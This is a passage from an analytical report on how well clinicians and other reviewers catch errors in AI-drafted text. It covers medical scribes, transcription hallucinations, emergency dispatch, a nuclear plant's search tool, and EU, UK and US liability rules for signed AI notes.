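Other studies score the general quality of notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* compares an AI scribe with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. The AI scribe's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Neither comparison measures how many errors clinicians removed from the drafts.

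To measure how often clinicians catch serious errors, auditors would compare the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same visit. At the UC Davis rate, 1,000 visits would produce about 53 drafts with a serious error. If clinicians caught 60% of these, the auditors could estimate the catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. They could also count errors that clinicians introduce while editing.

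The recording is the hardest part to obtain. Hospitals often keep the drafts and final notes, but the vendor in the Hawaiian pilot deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, and the Singapore scribe never stores the audio. To check whether its signed notes are correct, a hospital would have to arrange the audit in advance and get patients' consent to keep the recordings.

### How an error spreads to later summaries

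An error the reviewer misses becomes source material for later documents, some of which a model will also draft. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether unsupported diagnoses spread this way. They added synthetic AI text to records of 300 real hospital admissions from before language models existed.

For each test, a model rephrased a passage in an existing note. It then produced a second version that also mentioned, as an unconfirmed possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere in the record. Another model wrote a summary of the hospital stay from each version. Liu and colleagues counted the diagnosis as having spread if it appeared only in the summary of the second version.

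The main model repeated 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and almost never presented it as confirmed. Standard summary quality scores did not detectably change, so a hospital monitoring only those scores would have missed the problem.

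A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of the 14 had spread, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers had chosen the 24 pairs to include different outcomes, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often such diagnoses spread. They also tested only open models that hospitals can run themselves, and the leading commercial models might do better or worse.

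An error in a real record can spread each time the record is summarized. If each new summary had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating a wrong diagnosis, at least one of five summaries would repeat it 76% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because some diagnoses stand out more than others, and Liu and colleagues did not test repeated rounds. But each repetition adds another note that mentions the diagnosis, so a doctor who checks the latest summary against the record will find support for it, as will software that treats the record as correct.

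## Incident reports and use outside medicine

A false diagnosis in an AI summary can also affect which appointments a patient is offered. In London, the health service invited a man to a diabetes screening because an AI tool called Annie had written in his record that he had diabetes. The summary also listed suspected heart disease and a fake hospital address, as Nolan reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (2025). According to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, the entry appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It left out the tonsillitis and said he had come in with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina, though he had neither symptom.

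A person was supposed to prevent this mistake. A health service representative said the man's GP practice makes limited use of "supervised AI" and attributed the mistake to a one-off human error. But the patient himself requested his full records and traced the diagnosis to Annie. A practice can only know that such an error is a one-off if it has compared its other summaries with their source documents.

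Incident reports like this one can show how a check fails, but not how often. Nobody knows how many of Annie's summaries were correct, or how many wrong ones went unnoticed. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972, now also asks for reports of AI errors, because no central system in healthcare tracks them. In its survey of 124 people, mostly safety and quality managers, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs, and one respondent may answer for a hospital that produces thousands of drafts a week.

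Whether an error gets reported also depends on who reads the record. Healthwatch England, a watchdog for patients, found that patients had noticed errors by AI scribes that their GPs had missed, according to a news report carried by AInauten's *Doctors’ AI scribes get names of drugs and diagnoses wrong*. One woman's summary wrongly said that she had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. Patients are good second checkers in one respect, because they remember the visit and haven't already read the draft. But they can only correct records they see, and few would recognise a wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug.

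Errors that reviewers catch rarely become news. In one exception, clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, say they often have to correct notes drafted by the AI scribe Abridge. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports their complaint.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

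Some errors arise in transcription, before the language model starts writing. Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024) that hospitals were using Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, even though it sometimes invents whole sentences. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors matter. By then, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, according to Fortune (2024). Nabla had adapted the software to medical language, so error rates for the standard version may not apply to its tool.

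In the best-known measurement, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper. (Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke.) About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. Medical visits have many such pauses, for example when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

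Later researchers tested Whisper on recordings without any speech, where the correct transcript is blank. In a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues, the version called large-v3 wrote something for 40.3% of them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced the same version's rate on another set of recordings from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity, though this made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% without that loss of accuracy. These fixes protect only patients whose clinics use software that includes them. As *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, other developers have trained speech models on Whisper's transcripts. This could pass the fault on, although at least one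 such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than the original on long recordings.

*Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most of what Whisper invents during speech. That may be true if they read the transcript, especially when the invention is a stray subtitle phrase. But doctors usually read the finished note, in which a language model may have rewritten the invented sentence as ordinary clinical prose. Software that compares the note with the transcript will treat the sentence as supported, because the transcript contains the same invention. Only the recording, or the memory of someone who was there, can show that nobody said it.

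### Errors found before approval in Ontario

Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, asked medical professionals to check AI scribes before it approved them. Each vendor received the same two simulated recordings and submitted the notes its scribe produced. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026), the evaluators found that 12 of the 20 approved vendors' scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, including the finding "no masses found", which nobody in the recordings had discussed. Seventeen left out key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

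The evaluators caught these errors, but accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

The figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary visits. There were only two recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for most of the 12 wrong drugs. But the vendors produced their notes unsupervised and could have submitted the best of several attempts, so the scribes might do worse in practice.

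After the audit, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines tell Ontario's doctors to review the notes, but the approved AI scribes didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had. The auditor recommended that the scribes require this confirmation. It would at least leave a record, though a doctor can click a button without reading the note.

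### Outside the clinic

How well a person can check AI text depends partly on whether they have a source to compare it with, how much time they have, and whether someone else checks it independently. The settings below differ widely on all three. The times given are rough estimates based on the kind of work.

| Setting | What the reviewer can check against | Time for checking | Independent second check |
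|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe in a clinic | Memory of the visit, sometimes a transcript or recording | Minutes | Rare, unless the patient reads the note |
| Weather map for social media | Any ordinary map | Minutes or longer | None reported |
| Translation during an emergency call | Speech in a language the dispatcher may not understand | Seconds | An interpreter, after a delay |
| Summary of an emergency call | Memory of the call and the transcript | Seconds | None reported |
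| Ambulance record in a Seattle pilot | Handwritten notes and a transcript | Minutes | None named |
| Document search at a nuclear plant | The original documents | Usually minutes or longer | None reported |

### A weather map with invented towns

The US National Weather Service had nearly ideal conditions for a check and still published an obvious error. Its office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map that showed the nonexistent towns "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". A spokeswoman said a local office had used AI to create the base map and that staff had quickly corrected it. But Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the forecast was for a Saturday and the post stayed up until Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. An earlier post from the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, also had misspelled place names and carried the logo of Google's Gemini,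 though the agency didn't confirm that AI had made it.

Anyone who compared the Missoula map with a road atlas would have seen the problem. The agency hasn't said who, if anyone, was supposed to check it. The agency doesn't commonly use AI for public material, but it doesn't prohibit it either. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubts that forecasters would use generative AI for a forecast that directly affected public safety. That is plausible, but it depends on each local office's judgement. The agency has lost hundreds of employees in the past year, which makes it more tempting to use AI tools and to skip checks.

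### Emergency calls

A survey of 740 emergency communications workers found that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, testing or considering AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). Respondents wanted to start with routine tasks, including transcription, non-emergency calls and translation.

A translation can determine everything a dispatcher knows about an emergency. In Presidio County, Texas, software from Carbyne shows dispatchers a live translation of what the caller says. A dispatcher who doesn't speak the language can't check it, and if she asks the caller to confirm an address, the answer comes through the same software. The county used to phone an interpreter service, which added at least a minute, according to StateScoop. Many emergencies need a response in under two minutes, and some callers had probably hung up before the interpreter was ready. An unchecked translation may therefore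 be safer than a checked one that arrives too late. A call centre could also use both, sending help based on the software's translation while an interpreter joins the call.

Summaries are easier to check because the dispatcher heard the call, but she has very little time. Dispatchers in Highlands County, Florida, like pasting an AI summary of a call into the dispatch system instead of typing one, according to Motorola Solutions, which sells the software. Supervisors use the same summaries to follow events without listening to every call. A supervisor who hasn't heard the call has no reason to suspect that the house number in a summary is wrong.

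Seattle has used AI in live calls since December 2023. Software from the Danish company Corti listens to every medical emergency call and alerts the dispatcher when it rates the caller as suitable for a nurse line instead of an immediate ambulance. The dispatcher accepts or rejects the software's suggestion, just as a reviewer accepts or rejects a draft. The fire department says dispatchers keep the final authority and face no penalty for ignoring an alert (Beekman, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, 2026).

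Calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32%. Dispatchers may have found more callers who didn't need an ambulance, or they may have accepted bad suggestions. Nobody can tell which, because the department has no figures on how the software affects callers and the city doesn't track how long diverted callers wait. The department's medical director had hoped the alerts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but they didn't.

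Wrongly diverting a caller could be fatal. One caller, whose estate is suing, was sent to the nurse line in 2022, before the live alerts began. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead at home.

A 2019 memo warned the department that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, but nobody addressed this before the live alerts started, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). Experts now want the city to suspend the software until the city has completed a public evaluation. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that city officials have questioned the department and are considering tracking ambulance waits. Waiting times alone won't show whether the alerts are right. To find out, the city would have to compare the outcomes of callers whom dispatchers diverted after an alert with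 those of callers they diverted without one.

Other emergency services give AI a narrower role. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is introducing it in stages for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). New Orleans uses it to screen some duplicate reports of car crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Even in this narrow role, if two crashes happen near each other within minutes, the software might treat the second as a repeat of the first when no call-taker is free to notice.

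### Ambulance records in Seattle

The same fire department has planned its newest use of AI more carefully. In August 2026, it began a six-month pilot in which another Corti product drafts parts of the ambulance record. According to Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), the emergency medical technician (EMT) takes handwritten notes while treating the patient, and the software transcribes the conversation. The EMT corrects the transcript, and a language model then extracts the medical information. The EMT checks the result, which links back to the transcript, and pastes it into the patient's record.

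This plan has two strengths. The handwritten notes are made before the draft, so the EMT can compare the draft with something the software didn't influence. Correcting the transcript first also keeps a misheard drug name from reaching the language model. According to a footnote, however, the order of the steps may change during the pilot.

The assessment calls the handwritten notes the "source of truth", but it also says that EMTs abbreviate too much, misspell drugs and estimate the times of measurements, which the department hopes the software will fix. If the notes put a blood pressure reading at 14:10 and the software puts it at 14:16, the notes take precedence, although the software may well be right. The pilot doesn't keep a recording that could show which time is correct.

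The department also counts two human checks, one of the transcript and one of the extracted information, and treats this as better than a single check. The document describes both as the EMT's job and doesn't name a second person. An EMT who misheard the patient could easily make the same mistake in both checks. At least two EMTs may attend a complex call, so the department could ask the one who isn't writing the record to read the draft.

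The form has a question about metrics, but the department didn't name any in its answer. A simple one would be the share of records in which the pasted text contradicts the handwritten notes. It is unclear whether auditors could calculate this later. According to one sentence of the assessment, the department keeps nothing after the transfer, but according to the next, it stores the transcript and notes.

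### Document search at a nuclear plant

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) uses a language model tool at Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear plant, to search and summarise technical and regulatory documents, but keeps it away from the controls. Staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on such searches. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that a PG&E vice-president called the tool, made by Atomic Canyon, a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

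The tool's summaries might be wrong, but it can't change the documents themselves, which workers still read. When they do, they have a better source than most doctors have. The plant's state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the news, made two fact-finding visits and had no safety concerns.

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, argues that the search carries little risk because a worker who doesn't find a document can search the old way. That fallback works when the search returns nothing, but if it returns three of the four procedures that apply to a repair, the worker has no sign that one is missing. PG&E could test for this by having experienced staff list the relevant documents for a sample of past jobs without using the tool, then comparing their lists with the tool's results.

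Executives at both companies told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in running plants. If it drafted maintenance instructions, for instance, a reviewer would face the same problem as a doctor who approves a summary of a long record she hasn't read.

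## Laws and professional rules: who answers for an approved text

In Britain and the United States, a doctor who signs an AI draft answers for it to her professional regulator. The law is less clear about who must ensure that she can check the draft properly, and who pays if the check fails and a patient is harmed. It divides these duties among the reviewer, the deployer and the developer. Several rules place lighter duties on the developer or the deployer because a person is supposed to review the text.

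### What the reviewer takes on by signing

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the person who uses an AI scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the patient's record. The user must check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and must correct any errors before saving it. NHS England also suggests ending letters with a statement that a professional has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it.

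The General Medical Council, which licenses and disciplines UK doctors, requires them to keep clear and accurate records and makes no exception for text written by software. In the United States, a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards similarly holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. The federation can't discipline physicians, but the state boards it represents can. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, and Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, both warn against leaving so much to the clinician.

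Professional responsibility is different from liability to pay compensation. Under ordinary negligence law in both countries, a patient who sues over an error in a signed note has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused his injury. The error alone isn't enough. Her signature makes it hard to disown the text, but it doesn't prove that she read it carelessly. A doctor who checked a note properly and still missed an error may have a good defence.

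### What deployers and developers must do

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on organisations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs. If deployers have reason to think the system endangers health, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. "Necessary support" could arguably include enough time to read the drafts, but the article doesn't mention time.

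An employed doctor has no separate duties under this article. A self-employed doctor who uses an AI scribe in her own practice would be both the deployer and the reviewer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a modest requirement because a doctor can know about the bias and still miss a wrong dose. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and doesn't require tests with planted errors. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face.

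These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most haven't started. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes substantially. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

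EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* notes that Annex III includes software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatch or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of draft examples, lists as high-risk a system that listens to live calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker. Seattle's alert software would therefore probably count as high-risk in Europe, even though the dispatcher makes the decision. A tool that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords would not be classed as high-risk. That distinction is questionable on safety grounds, because a wrong house number in a transcript can send an ambulance to the wrong address.

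Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a medical device is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it. Simple Class I devices are not high-risk because manufacturers certify them themselves, as RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains. Devices in Class IIa or above need an outside assessment, so whether an AI scribe is high-risk depends largely on its class.

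Sweden's Medical Products Agency has concluded in a preliminary report that one AI medical scribe belongs at least in Class IIa, because clinicians later use its notes to make decisions. On this reasoning, a doctor's approval of the note doesn't change the class. This account comes from *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026) by Tandem Health, which makes the scribe. Tandem obtained Class IIa certification in May 2026, so it would benefit if its competitors had to do the same, but it also reports that the agency faulted Tandem's earlier classification. If other EU countries agree with Sweden, ordinary AI scribes will become high-risk systems under the AI Act in August 2028. The Commission may reduce the Act's duties for them where device law already has equivalent ones.

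NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* already tells deployers to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, train users and audit the notes regularly. They should also collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It lists automation bias as a risk to mitigate. A hospital that followed this advice would have some of the evidence described as missing in earlier sections, but the guidance doesn't specify how many notes to audit or what error rate is acceptable.

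### Lighter duties when a person reviews the text

Some rules treat human review as a reason to regulate the software less.

| Rule | Condition | What becomes lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules in Great Britain | The scribe only summarises the visit, for a clinician to review | The developer doesn't have to meet device requirements |
| US medical device rules | A professional can review the basis of the software's advice | The developer doesn't have to meet device requirements |
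| EU AI Act, draft examples | An official checks an AI summary before deciding on benefits | The developer and deployer avoid the high-risk duties |
| California's AB 3030 | A licensed provider reads and reviews a message to a patient | The deployer can leave out the AI disclaimer |
| NHS England's advice on records | A professional signs off the note | The deployer can delete the recording and transcript |

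The British rule is almost the opposite of the Swedish one. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, classes an AI scribe that summarises a visit for a clinician to review as an administrative tool (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). It classes a scribe that files its notes unreviewed and orders tests by itself as a medical device. Because that scribe does both, the example doesn't show how the MHRA would classify one that only filed its notes unreviewed.

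British policy has also changed quickly. In June 2025, NHS England required any AI scribe that summarised consultations to have at least Class 1 medical device status, according to SSLMCs, which represents GPs. NHS England held the organisation or the individual clinician liable for using a tool that didn't comply. Thirteen months later, the MHRA decided that many of these tools weren't medical devices.

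The evidence on how errors spread supports the Swedish reasoning, since the next doctor reads the note as part of the record and may prescribe from it. The British test, however, depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, and a risky product can still have an administrative purpose. Under the MHRA's approach, an administrative scribe becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if the software is unchanged. The EU's Court of Justice seems to give advertising less weight. Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device* reports that, in a case about hospital wristbands, the court required a product to actually serve a medical purpose or be capable of doing so.

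In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress excluded some clinical decision support software whose advice a professional can check. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which isn't binding, explains the four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

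The FDA recommends meeting the last condition by describing in plain language how the developer built and tested the software and which data it used. It also recommends that the software show the professional what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. The second recommendation is probably more useful to a reviewer, because she can't use a summary of a language model's training to check whether a sentence about a patient is true.

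The FDA doesn't apply the exclusion to urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical. The FDA's reasoning could also apply to decisions that aren't urgent, because a doctor with a full schedule can lack time to review advice on those too.

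Software that gives a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, normally fails the third condition. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In several of the guidance's examples, a professional has to review, revise and finalise the output. Advice software for patients gets no such exclusion, because no professional reviews the advice before the patient acts on it.

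The European exemption is narrower. In its draft examples, the European Commission would exempt software that summarises a conversation between an official and a benefits applicant, because the official was present and can check the summary. The same reasoning fits a doctor using an AI scribe, but the exemption applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. It wouldn't cover a scribe that counts as high-risk because it is a Class IIa device.

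California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when AI has written a message about their health and to explain how to reach a person. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't specify how careful the review must be. Flawed replies like those in Biro's experiment could reach Californian patients without the disclaimer if a physician had read them. A patient who knew that AI had written the advice might call to confirm it.

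None of the five rules depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. A developer or deployer gets the same relief whether its reviewers catch 90% of flawed drafts or 30%. Regulators could change this by asking for a catch rate, measured with planted errors, before they accept review as a safeguard.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume that a product was defective or caused the damage unless the company proves otherwise. These powers matter because patients could rarely find out for themselves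 why a model wrote a particular sentence.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced because someone else also contributed to the harm. A developer therefore can't reduce what it owes a patient by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor's employer.

Some countries will miss the deadline. Austria still had only a ministry's draft law after its consultation closed on 12 November 2026, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Patients generally can't use a directive directly against a private company until their country has put it into national law. It is also unclear how courts will date an AI scribe that a hospital bought in 2025 and the developer has updated monthly since.

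A bigger uncertainty is whether a false sentence counts as a defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive covers software, but its preamble still excludes information as such. A developer could argue that "no drug allergies" is only information. The patient could reply that the product, unlike a newspaper, exists only to record a conversation accurately. The patient's argument seems stronger, but the court hasn't yet considered it.

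### What contracts add

Contracts between scribe companies and hospitals are mostly confidential, but the public terms of the underlying models' developers show how a developer can pass responsibility on. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, users must check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's usage policy from September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain healthcare advice before anyone finalises it, and makes the customer responsible for its accuracy.

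In their 2025 business terms, both companies promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but made no similar promise about claims from injured patients. They also limited most of their liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous year. If a scribe contract had the same limit, a clinic that paid $5,000 a year and settled a patient's claim for $1 million could recover about $5,000 from the developer. The limit would bind only the clinic, since the patient never signed the contract.

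NHS England advises trusts and practices to settle roles and liability with the supplier in the contract. It warns that the trust may be liable if the supplier doesn't have enough insurance or doesn't accept full responsibility.

### The allergy case in England

Suppose the patient with stomach pain tells his doctor about his penicillin allergy, but the scribe writes "no drug allergies". The doctor signs the note. Two weeks later his *H. pylori* test comes back positive, and a colleague who has read the note prescribes amoxicillin. The patient has a severe allergic reaction that leaves him with a lasting injury.

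He would normally sue the hospital trust or GP practice, which is liable for its staff's negligence. It may also owe him a duty of care that it can't delegate to a supplier. NHS England expects liability to default to the trust or practice unless someone can show that another party is liable, though the trust could then take action against the supplier.

To prove that the doctor was negligent, the patient would need expert evidence that no responsible body of doctors would have signed the note as she did. NHS England's instruction to check every note would help him. The trust might cite experiments like Biro's to argue that competent doctors often miss plausible errors in fluent text. A judge could accept that or decide that an allergy entry is too important to skim. The colleague may be easier to blame, because doctors are supposed to ask about allergies before prescribing penicillin. The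 patient must also show that he probably wouldn't have received the drug if the note had been correct.

What the patient said may be the hardest thing to prove. NHS England allows deployers to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the note, unless the deployers need these to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy. So by the time of the reaction, the evidence could be the patient's word against a signed record. An older entry listing the allergy would support him, but it would also raise the question of why neither doctor looked at it.

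Deletion could also hurt the trust. To recover money from the supplier, the trust would have to show that the scribe, not the doctor, wrote the false line. It would need the original draft and editing history to show this, and the recording to prove that the draft was wrong. A deployer that keeps all three for a few months protects both its patients and its own claim, though with some loss of privacy.

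The patient could also try suing the developer. English law makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it is unsettled whether software supplied online counts as a product under the 1987 act. If it doesn't, he would have to prove that the developer was negligent. If the MHRA's guidance applies, the scribe isn't a medical device, so he couldn't point to a breach of device rules. NHS England calls liability for AI products "largely uncharted", with little case law.

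The same patient might have a stronger claim in Belfast. EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland, which must also implement the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If the scribe reached the market after that date, the patient could claim against the developer without proving negligence, and the doctor's failure to catch the error wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the patient.

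### The same case in California

In California, the patient would probably sue the doctor who signed the note, the colleague who prescribed the drug and their medical group. State law generally bars hospitals from employing doctors, though a patient can sometimes hold a hospital responsible for doctors who appeared to work for it. The patient would need experts to testify that reasonably careful doctors would have noticed the false entry or asked about allergies again. As in England, he must show that the mistake probably caused his injury.

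AB 3030 would make little difference to the note itself, because the law covers messages to patients. It could matter if the clinic had also sent the patient an AI-written summary of the visit that said "no drug allergies". The summary would need a disclaimer only if no doctor had reviewed it. If the clinic left out a required disclaimer, it would break the law, but the patient would still have to show that the omission contributed to his injury, perhaps because a warning would have led him to read the summary more carefully.

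He has a financial reason to add the developer to the lawsuit. California caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice claims against healthcare providers, and a software company isn't a healthcare provider. He could argue that the scribe was defective or that the developer had tested it carelessly. A state law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars developers and users from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer could still argue that it had told doctors to check every note and that the doctor's signature was the real cause.

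Whether a scribe is a "product" is uncertain here too. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. She distinguished defects in the app from the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind California courts, but a scribe's developer would probably use the same distinction to argue that a false sentence is content rather than a defect. The patient would argue that the design was defective, for example because the software didn't compare the allergy entry with the transcript.

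If the jury found both the doctor and the developer liable, it would assign each a percentage of the fault. Under California law, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, though the patient can generally collect all his medical costs and lost earnings from either. If the jury put 80% of the blame on the doctor for signing, the developer would owe only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering. Under the EU directive, it could owe the patient the full amount.

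The evidence could also disappear in California. Some vendors delete recordings within weeks, and a patient may take longer than that to recover and find a lawyer. If he sues, he can demand the draft, the editing history and the log of how long the doctor had the note open, if they still exist. There seems to be no published American ruling on who is liable when a doctor signs a scribe's false entry, so neither side could predict how a court would weigh a log showing she had the note open for nine seconds.

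## Arguments and juror studies: whether the reviewer should carry the blame

British and American doctors answer to their regulators for the AI text they sign. Whether they should also carry the blame when a check fails is a matter of dispute. The case for blaming the reviewer rests on four premises:

1. She knows the patient or the site, so she can see errors that others can't.
2. She can reject the draft.
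3. She has a licence to lose and insurance that can pay the victim.
4. She will check more carefully if she expects to answer for mistakes.

According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue on moral grounds that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because software can't accept a risk or take responsibility for an outcome. That is a good reason for some person to answer to the patient, but it doesn't follow that that person should be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

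### What the reviewer knows

The doctor who has just seen the patient with stomach pain is the best available judge of the note about him. She heard him mention penicillin, and no engineer or hospital manager can say from memory whether the AI scribe changed "sometimes" to "frequently". The first premise is about as strong as it could be for AI scribes.

The case for blaming the reviewer is weaker when several people each have only part of the relevant information. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses the discharge of newborn babies as a test case. Whether a baby can go home depends on the records, what nurses have seen at the bedside and what the parents have learned to do. The person who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary may know only some of this. Atiku and colleagues use "oversight asymmetry" to describe situations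 where a named reviewer must check a text but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. They developed the idea from 64 Reddit threads, and their main evidence on AI documentation comes from four of them, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

Some faults can't be seen in any single text. The law professor Nicholson Price cites software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's X-rays instead of signs of disease (The Regulatory Review, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, 2026). In a Lancet viewpoint summarised in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a lone reviewer will also miss harms that affect some groups more than others. For example, a doctor can correct a drug name that an AI scribe misheard,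 but she can't learn from one transcript that it mishears Black patients more often. The deployer and the developer could find that out by comparing thousands of visits.

### Whether she can reject the draft

Any doctor can delete an AI scribe's draft and write her own note. But Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and the way hospitals work often reduce review to a cursory approval, which makes the oversight symbolic. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that relying on doctors' review moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Doctors who already have too little time for their patients become the final guarantors of software whose workings they can't inspect.

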